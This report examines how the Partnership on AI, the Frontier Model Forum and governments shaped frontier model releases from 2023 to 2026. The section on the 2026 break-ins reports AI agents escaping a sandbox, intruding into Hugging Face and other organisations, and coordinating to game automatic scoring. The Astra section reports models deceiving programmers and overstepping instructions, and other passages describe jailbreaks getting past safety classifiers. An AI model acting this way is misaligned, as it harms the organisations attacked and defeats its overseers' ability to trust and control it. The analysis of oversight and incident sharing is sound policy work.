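Meta held back the weights of a leading model, released those of a small one, and later released those of a large one. This order resembles what the Partnership had recommended, but nothing connects it with the guidance, and competition explains the timing at least as well. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) described how Meta released its weights before two Western rivals, Reflection and Mistral, could release theirs. He also calculated that without the new models from Meta and Reflection,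 more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI came closest to doing what the Partnership suggested. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was already selling access to similarly capable models through its interface, so it had some experience of how people used them.

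OpenAI's test closely matched the one in the Partnership's 2024 report and came a year later, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI adopted the Partnership's advice. OpenAI based its decision on its own framework and did not credit the Partnership. Critics of Llama 3.1 had also publicly asked for such a test, and any security team considering an open release might have thought of it.

Chinese developers had no part in writing the guidance, and there is no sign that they used it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, were among the strongest open-weight models. But they generally trailed the best closed models, so their developers could have classed them as "advanced" and avoided the recommendation to restrict access first. It is therefore hard to say that these developers broke the norm, which they had never accepted and which might not have covered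 their models.

Their releases still limited what the guidance could achieve, because restraint by American companies matters less if an outsider soon releases a comparable model. After Baidu left, the Partnership had no member through which it could encourage the same restraint in China.

### Case studies of AI-made media

The Partnership had more success with its February 2023 Synthetic Media Framework. Eighteen supporters wrote case studies for it about their own practice. Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok were among the first supporters, according to Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later.

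The first eleven case studies, collected in Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024), were quite specific. Bumble, a dating service, explained how it tried to stop fake profiles. D-ID, a video company, described getting consent to digitally recreate victims of domestic violence.

The BBC used AI to conceal a news source's identity, while CBC News in Canada decided against doing so. Both presented their decision as an application of the framework. This suggests that the framework shaped their reasoning more than their decisions, though readers could at least compare that reasoning.

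The case studies also changed the Partnership's advice. Google reported that a label stating only whether AI had made or edited something could make it harder for people to judge whether to trust it. Microsoft and its networking site LinkedIn described showing users details of where an image came from. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) recommended that companies give such context instead of relying on yes-or-no labels, and make the signals consistent across platforms. It noted that its sample was limited.

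It is harder to show that the framework changed what the companies did, since each wrote its own account and may have described plans it already had. The clearest sign of adoption is Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), a handbook published that July, which refers developers who use Llama to the Partnership's practices on synthetic media for further advice on transparency. Although Meta cited the Partnership on labelling, it did not cite the Partnership's guidance on release when it released Llama 3.1 that same month.

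The Partnership had also promised yearly case examples, or similar public reporting, for the deployment guidance, but its list of work on the guidance contains none. Without such reports, outsiders have to infer from announcements and test results whether a company followed the advice, as with Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss.

### Why labels were easier to agree on

Labels are another "network" standard in Cihon's sense, while withholding a model's weights is not. A company can also label AI-made images without delaying its product, and it can quickly change a label that confuses people. The public can see labels, whereas only the developer knows how thoroughly it tested a model.

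Agreement on labels did not solve the problem of open weights, because even this easier norm depends partly on decisions about releasing weights. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can add a hidden mark to every picture. Srikumar and colleagues pointed out that someone who downloads a model can run it without the part that adds the mark, and that no robust method existed for marking text from any model. The Partnership made a similar point to the US government after one of its case studies examined the use of open models around elections. It wrote that measures that relied on "good actors" had limits but were still worth having because they slowed the spread of harmful material.

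### The Partnership's account of its influence

The Partnership has presented the guidance mainly as a contribution to policy. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, published in November 2024, it offered its experience to the European officials preparing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. It stressed that more than 40 institutions had taken part and that advice should vary with the type of model and release. It did not name any release that the guidance had changed.

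The guidance has received modest international recognition. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes it, which helps companies and governments find it but does not show that anyone adopted it. The Partnership had also urged the US government to promote voluntary frameworks such as its own and to take them into account before choosing other measures. If few developers can show that they follow such a framework, officials have little reason to rely on it instead of a rule.

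### From models to agents

The Partnership named AI agents as its next focus in November 2024. Its 2023 guidance had already touched on the subject, since one of its four questions about frontier models was whether a model could act directly in the world. That ability was a reasonable sign of an unusual system in 2023, but many ordinary products had it by 2026. Meta designed even the small Muse Glimmer for agents that run constantly on a user's own computer, so someone who read the question literally could class Muse Glimmer as a frontier model, although it was far from the most capable.

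The Partnership's 2025 work on detecting agents' failures is easiest to apply to agents that run on a company's own servers, where the company can stop one that goes wrong. The company cannot stop an agent that someone has downloaded unless that person installs the same checks. Developers of open-weight agents therefore still have their main opportunity to prevent harm before release, and the Partnership's advice on that stage has changed least since 2023.

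## What has the Frontier Model Forum done since 2023?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on 26 July 2023. At the time, all four were among the companies helping the Partnership on AI draft its guidance on foundation models. They promised to use their expertise to reduce the risks of the most advanced models, to support industry standards, and to share best practices with one another, lawmakers and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*.

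The launch coverage does not explain why the four companies wanted a new body when the Partnership already existed. Confino noted in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (2023) that earlier that month the four, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House. One of these was to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards on frontier safety. The Partnership could have served as that forum, so the commitment explains the timing better than the choice of a new body.

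A better explanation is the kind of information the companies wanted to exchange. Suppose a company finds a prompt that makes its chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It will want to warn the few rivals whose models may have the same weakness, and tell nobody else until they have fixed it. A small group of developers suits this task better than the Partnership's large and varied membership.

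Because the Forum admitted only companies, its founders also did not have to argue with critics such as Access Now about whether to build a product at all. There is no evidence that they limited membership for this reason, and they kept working with the Partnership.

### Who pays, who decides and who may join

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Chris Meserole is its executive director. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board. By contrast, half of the Partnership's directors come from non-profit organisations. In 2023 the Forum's founders also promised an advisory board, which could have brought in outsiders, but *Our mission* does not mention one. The page also does not give the size of the fees or the number of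 staff.

US tax law allows trade associations to lobby, but the Forum says it does not. Whether that is true depends on how lobbying is defined. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. The Forum has sent US agencies comments on testing standards and the security of AI agents, which would count under Fagan's definition. However, US disclosure law generally exempts replies to an agency's public request. The Forum's members can still lobby for themselves.

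To join, a company has to meet several conditions, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* set out in 2024:

- It has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- It publicly acknowledges the risks of such models and publishes guidelines for assessing and reducing them.
- It reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and these reviews may delay or suspend a release.
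- It supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It takes part in the Forum's work and helps to fund it for at least three years.

The third condition comes closest to a norm about frontier decisions. A company meets it by having a process that could stop a release, even if it has never stopped one. Still, this condition is stricter than the Partnership's tenets.

The Forum also defines "frontier" more broadly than the Partnership, whose definition left out even the leading chatbots of 2023. For membership, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 therefore qualifies if it outperforms every model widely available by December 2025, even if several newer models are better.

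By May 2026 Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders. Neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer was a member. Some Chinese developers could probably have met the capability requirement, since the definition admits companies that are months behind the leader. They would also have had to meet the safety conditions and be admitted to a group of American competitors.

### Reports and grants

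The Forum's output consists mostly of documents, as the Frontier Model Forum's own list of publications shows.

| Type | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Issue briefs | Short papers on single topics, including red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) in 2023, measuring computing power in 2024 and thresholds in 2025 |
| Technical reports | Five longer papers between April 2025 and February 2026, on capability assessments, choosing risks and thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments and cyber risks |
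| Research updates | Frontier AI and nuclear security, January 2026 |
| Public comments | Replies to US agencies, including one on the security of AI agents in March 2026 |

The Forum also funds researchers through the AI Safety Fund. In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic donors pledged more than $10 million to start the fund. In June 2025 the Forum reported on grants for work on AI and biological risks, and that December it announced another group of recipients. The original pledge is useful money for a university laboratory but a very small sum for companies as large as the founders. It would have covered a little over a year of the Partnership's spending at its 2024 rate.

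The technical reports deal with safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares ways of setting the thresholds in these policies. A company could base a threshold on the amount of computing power used to train a model, which is easy to count but is a weak indicator of what the model can do. It could use the probability and size of the harm, which matter most but are very hard to estimate. Or it could choose a capability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

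The Forum found that capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than computing power is, and that companies can measure them more easily than numerical risk. It also acknowledged that a capability threshold used alone may not account for how people would use the system after its release. Two equally capable models pose different risks if one company sells access to a few hospitals and the other lets anyone download the weights.

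Two months later the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) described how developers assess whether a model has reached such a threshold. They first work out with specialists how someone might cause harm, and then test whether the model would help. The tests vary greatly in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. Developers choose methods based on their resources, the capabilities they expect the model to have and how they plan to release it. The Forum called the report a field-wide perspective and a "snapshot of current practices", and warned that it did not describe any single organisation's method.

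Two companies could each carry out a capability assessment in the Forum's sense and reach different decisions about equally capable models. In a hypothetical case, both adopt the threshold that a model must not give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus. The first company gives its model 500 exam questions, finds that it scores below experts, and launches it. The second recruits 40 volunteers and asks half to plan the laboratory work with the model and half with only the internet. The volunteers with the model do much better, so the company delays its launch to add safeguards.

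The report therefore gives companies a common vocabulary and a sensible order of work, but each company still decides how strong the evidence must be, who judges it and what happens next. A rival or regulator that wanted to accuse a company of breaking a norm would have trouble identifying the norm.

The Forum has since tried to narrow these differences in two fields. Its May 2025 brief on biology described an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, the point at which a model may need further tests or stronger safeguards. The Forum based this on discussions among its members and with outside biosafety specialists. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identified a similar consensus on hacking, based on discussions among member companies. In assessing this risk, each company must also weigh how much its model helps defenders, because the same skill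 can find a flaw to repair it or to exploit it. This is reasonable to consider, but it also gives a company that wants to launch a model an argument for doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum seems to have described its members' safety practices rather than created them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, well before the Forum's first technical report. In its June 2025 report on choosing risks and thresholds, the Forum set out to examine how its members develop their frameworks, so it learned mainly from the companies. A written account could help companies that start later. The shared thresholds might also turn private policies into a norm over time, but only if someone compares what each company did with what the group agreed.

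### Six companies agree to share warnings

The Forum's most distinctive work is its channel for sharing confidential information. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers particular to frontier AI. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling what the agreement would cover and what legal protection it needed, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

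| Category | What it covers | Examples from the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of a cyberattack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

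Before the agreement, the Forum had tested the idea with material its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

Such a channel is useful, for example, when a company discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. The same prompt may well work on other companies' chatbots, because companies train their models in similar ways. The company loses very little by warning its rivals, and it may later need a warning from them. If it told the public instead, criminals could use the prompt before anyone had blocked it.

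Under the third category, a company that discovered in testing that an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyberattack could tell its rivals, who would then know to check their own models for the same ability. AI safety strategists had hoped rivals would share this kind of early knowledge. But the agreement is voluntary, so a company may keep the discovery to itself, and a company that receives the warning may still launch its own model right away.

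Only member companies see the information that other members share through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. A company may not use a rival's warning simply to build a better product. These limits protect trade secrets and help companies comply with competition law.

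The Forum has published two accounts of the results. In February 2026 it reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. Such prompts could come from an honest researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a particular virus spreads. Each company must decide which of them its models should answer, and a model that refuses too many is of little use to scientists.

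In May the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results "promising" and wrote that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither account describes any of these improvements or gives the number of warnings or how quickly anyone acted on them. Some details, such as working jailbreaks, should stay secret, but publishing the number of warnings would not help an attacker. The claim that the channel made models safer rests entirely on the word of an organisation that the companies fund and govern.

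The channel is also narrower than the founders intended. In 2023 they gave the Forum a mandate to set up ways for companies, governments and other interested parties to share information. Almost three years later, only the six companies were taking part. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with other frontier developers first, and was still exploring what it might share with governments.

### Rivals unite against copying

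In April 2026, Urwin reported in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share details of how to counter a more commercial problem, "adversarial distillation".

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a large model and trains a smaller one on the answers. The answers may show how the larger model reasons, provide new training data, or serve as a benchmark for the smaller model. Developers commonly use the technique, but the three companies objected to rivals using it covertly on their models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this after it released its R1 model in early 2025. Anthropic later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google reported an increase in such attempts at the end of 2025 but did not name anyone.

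Shared evidence can help here much as it does with jailbreaks. If Anthropic blocks a network of accounts for sending suspicious prompts, the operators may move to OpenAI. OpenAI could recognise them sooner if Anthropic had shared a description of the pattern.

The effort has a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Urwin pointed out that other countries could distil American models to develop powerful software and weapons, and a copy need not keep the original's safeguards. Distillation also fits the Forum's category of threats fairly well. But it lets a competitor build a much cheaper product without paying for the research, so the companies would have had a strong reason to fight it even if every copy had been harmless.

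Protecting these assets seems to have been easier than restraining releases. There is no public example of the Forum asking a member to delay a model, or of a member agreeing to. A company that shares evidence of copying gives up no revenue and hurts only firms outside the Forum, whereas one that delays a model loses revenue immediately and helps other members.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Forum, because nobody gave it the job of restraining releases. Its mandates are to identify best practices, advance safety science and help members share information. It had also spent a year on jailbreaks, weapons and hacking before its work on distillation became public, so it can handle subjects with no obvious commercial return. The companies give up little by sharing information on these subjects, and the founders chose mandates that rarely require any of them to give up something valuable.

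The effort against distillation may also make it harder to bring Chinese developers into any agreement to delay releases, because the Forum's members now use their main channel for cooperation partly to defend themselves against those developers.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that Forum members were testing broke into the computers of real organisations. This was a good test of the channel because the Forum lists offensive hacking and autonomy among its capabilities of concern, and all the companies involved had signed the agreement.

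There were two main sets of incidents. In the first, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied the sandbox with program files, used it to reach the internet, and then entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

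The second set came from Irregular, a start-up that tests models' hacking abilities and worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. The dates below come mainly from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

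| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during Irregular's tests |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible and announces it |
| Late July | Irregular tells the developers about the fault in its tests |
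| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a similar incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports on Hugging Face |
| 18 September | Google confirms the Gemini break-ins after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI led the investigation of its own incident and worked with Hugging Face, which published a separate account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. It limited the two groups' review to the week of 7 to 13 July, but gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

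The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, corrected OpenAI's July account, which said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. They found that the agents could already produce an answer to any of the exercises by cheating. According to Forlini, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as honest ones. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The correction was important for every company that trains agents, because a model that looks up answers calls for different precautions from one that organises to hide its cheating.

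OpenAI told Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software, the owners of other affected services and the public. Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had entered. Governments did not always find out quickly. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

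The public record does not show whether any of the companies used the Forum's channel. OpenAI did not mention the Forum in its notice about Hugging Face, although it named several other organisations it was working with. This omission proves little, because the channel is confidential and the companies could have exchanged warnings without disclosing it publicly.

The channel could not have prevented the break-ins unless a member had noticed them sooner, and monitoring inside the companies was weaker than the channel itself. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack. Irregular's tests went wrong in May, but the company did not tell the developers until late July.

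From late July, the channel could have helped members compare findings and check for similar problems. Irregular could already do some of this, since it knew which tests had gone wrong and could alert the developers concerned. Other clients had less information. In August, Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that the company would not say whether the fault had affected anyone else. A developer outside the Forum would have had to rely on Irregular or the news.

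The companies did not coordinate their announcements. Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's, although Irregular described the incidents at all four companies as the same issue. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public had taken the incidents for separate escapes by different models, when much of the problem was one badly configured test at one supplier. A joint statement in early August could have made that clear and told other developers what to check.

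The Forum's agreement did not require such a statement. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the Forum had distinguished voluntary, continuous information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority. It recommended voluntary sharing for near misses and minor incidents, and formal reporting for serious incidents that met a clear definition. The break-ins would have been good candidates for formal reporting, but the Forum does not receive such reports or require its members to make them.

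Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that by mid-September his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The article does not mention the Forum, and Lehane named only two of OpenAI's five fellow members, so this work may have been separate from the Forum. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies were also planning a standards authority, whose expected tasks included rules for reporting incidents.

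### Useful plumbing, or self-governance without outside eyes?

In the favourable view, the Forum does a modest technical job that nobody else was doing. Six competing companies have agreed on a way to warn one another about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, with lawyers' approval and limits on how each may use what it learns. Building this took a year and would have been very hard during an emergency. A body with a hundred members could not have kept the material secret, and companies might have been afraid to admit their mistakes to a body that could punish them.

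The Frontier Model Forum made a similar argument for keeping its channel separate from official reporting. A company will hesitate to warn its rivals about a flaw if doing so obliges it to report the flaw to a regulator. This is a real difficulty, and the Forum drew on the experience of aviation and nuclear power in considering it.

The same separation worries people who want outside scrutiny. The six companies could all know about a serious weakness in frontier models while the governments responsible for public safety did not. The Forum also wants the companies that would have to report incidents to help define which incidents count. They know the technology best but also have the most to gain from a narrow definition. When the Forum was founded, Fagan told Confino that regulators would always know less than the companies and would have to rely on their expertise. Fagan thought policymakers,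 not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence. Policymakers need a source of information besides the industry to do that.

The Hugging Face investigation supports the critics on this point. METR and Redwood had access to only one week of events, at OpenAI's invitation, and still corrected the company's explanation of why its agents had attacked. Nobody outside the member companies has published a comparable review of the Forum's channel. The Forum could commission one on the same terms, with reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements and publish only aggregate figures on how many warnings members sent, how long the others took to act, and how many flaws they fixed.

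## Who decided how frontier models were released from 2023 to 2026?

Each leading developer made its own decisions about releasing frontier models until mid-2026, when the US government began to take part. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, but there is no public evidence that they decide together when to launch a model. The table covers seven decisions and any part that an industry or multistakeholder body played in them.

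| Date | Decision | Who decided | Stated reason | Part of any body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Release GPT-4 through an interface and keep its size and training secret | OpenAI | Competition and safety, for the secrecy | None on record |
| April 2026 | Offer a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations only | Anthropic | The model's skill at hacking | None on record |
| 12 June 2026 | Take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | US Commerce Department, by export controls | A way round Fable's safeguards | None on record |
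| Late June 2026 | Limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | White House asked, OpenAI agreed | Capabilities like those of Mythos | None on record |
| 30 June 2026 | Let Fable 5 return | Commerce Department, after talks with Anthropic | New security commitments | None on record |
| August–September 2026 | Delay GPT-6 Astra, then release it with limits | OpenAI | The model's skill at hacking | None on record |
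| 28 September 2026 | Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Deception and overstepping instructions in tests | None on record |

The bodies probably had no real say in these cases, since there is no record of their involvement, while other outsiders left many traces, including phone calls, official letters and test reports. They may still have played some part, because the Forum's channel is confidential.

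The Forum did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4, but the Partnership on AI did. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and spent months testing it with more than 50 outside experts. It also asked forecasters how the release might speed up a race among developers. According to OpenAI's system card, a document on the model's risks and tests, the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect. OpenAI went ahead with the release in March 2023. It had considered the trade-off that worried AI safety strategists, but it chose its own advisers and was free to disregard them.

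Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos. The model found thousands of unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access to the preview from April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Starting with restricted access matched the Partnership's 2023 guidance, but nothing shows that Anthropic was following it, and the company had obvious reasons of its own to limit access to such an effective hacking tool.

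### The government takes Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked those that looked like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups to attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

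Two days after the launch, Amazon phoned administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

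At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter that put the models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The government's influence was decisive in this case. Anthropic had a plan, but after the government intervened, the company did something it publicly opposed. Structured access made the reversal possible.

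The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. It had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

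Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about this particular jailbreak, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. Officials who had known about the problem for a day could not rule out that someone would find a worse version.

An agreed scale of severity would have helped both sides, and Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had none. The Forum was almost three years old by then, and both Amazon and Anthropic had signed its agreement to share information about jailbreaks. Neither has disclosed whether Amazon used that channel before it called the government. After the shutdown Anthropic began to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that were using Mythos for defence. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

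- Capability gain: how much more an attacker can do than with existing tools.
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack the technique works for.
- Ease of use: how much skill and how many attempts it takes.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. Strategists had hoped a forum would produce shared standards like this one. The four named companies all belong to the Forum, but Anthropic presented the standard as a project of its own partners, and work on it began only after a crisis.

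The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic said throughout that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical grounds.

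### GPT-5.6 and the unwritten rule

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to give the model only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

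OpenAI may have had little freedom to refuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic had lost its newest models less than two weeks earlier, and an official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

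Critics objected that nobody outside the government knew the rule. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office argued that developers might delay releases and customers might avoid American models if the government could cut off access under unpublished requirements. The Partnership and the Forum had published plenty of guidance but could not make companies follow it, and the government, which had that power, had not published a standard.

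### OpenAI delays one Astra and cancels another

OpenAI's next delay came in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its upcoming model, Astra, after concluding that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

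OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it held back some larger training runs until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, its main rival, had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were founders of the Forum, but neither cited a shared standard for when a developer should pause.

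OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why the company then went ahead. Specialists had confirmed that Astra reached the Critical level. It broke out of a protected browser and combined several flaws to take full control of an operating system. OpenAI therefore strengthened the safeguards and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

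OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed tempting security systems nearby. OpenAI's agents had been doing ExploitGym exercises when they attacked Hugging Face. In the tests that imitated those original conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

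Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute published less reassuring results. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it invented identities to deceive programmers and used fake accounts to post comments opposing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so both results may be correct. However, OpenAI alone had decided which tests were enough for release.

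On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

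This is a clear case of a leading developer giving up a planned launch for safety reasons, though some circumstances made it easier. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had launched two more models the week before. It also planned to keep using the same base model for later versions. After June, any company had reason to fear how the government might respond to a model that misbehaved in public.

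Jackson called OpenAI's decision to cancel "seemingly unilateral". He praised it but argued that a private company should not make such a decision, because competitors with more to gain might choose differently. OpenAI's decision did not bind any other company, whereas a forum that had persuaded OpenAI to cancel could have asked Google or Meta to apply the same test.

### The rules that companies did have

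Companies began publishing safety frameworks like OpenAI's in 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models and later became METR, promoted the idea and helped Anthropic with its policy. Anthropic published that policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A company usually writes its own framework, runs the tests and judges the results, and it can change the terms.

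Governments meanwhile asked companies for joint commitments. In July 2023 the White House obtained promises from seven companies, and nine more signed later. The companies agreed to have models tested internally and externally before release, protect model weights from theft, help people recognise AI-made content and report publicly on what their models could do. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to GPT-4.

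Companies made the next set of commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea convened in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, in February 2025, and to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No other joint commitment came as close to a norm for when to develop or deploy frontier models, but each company still set its own limits.

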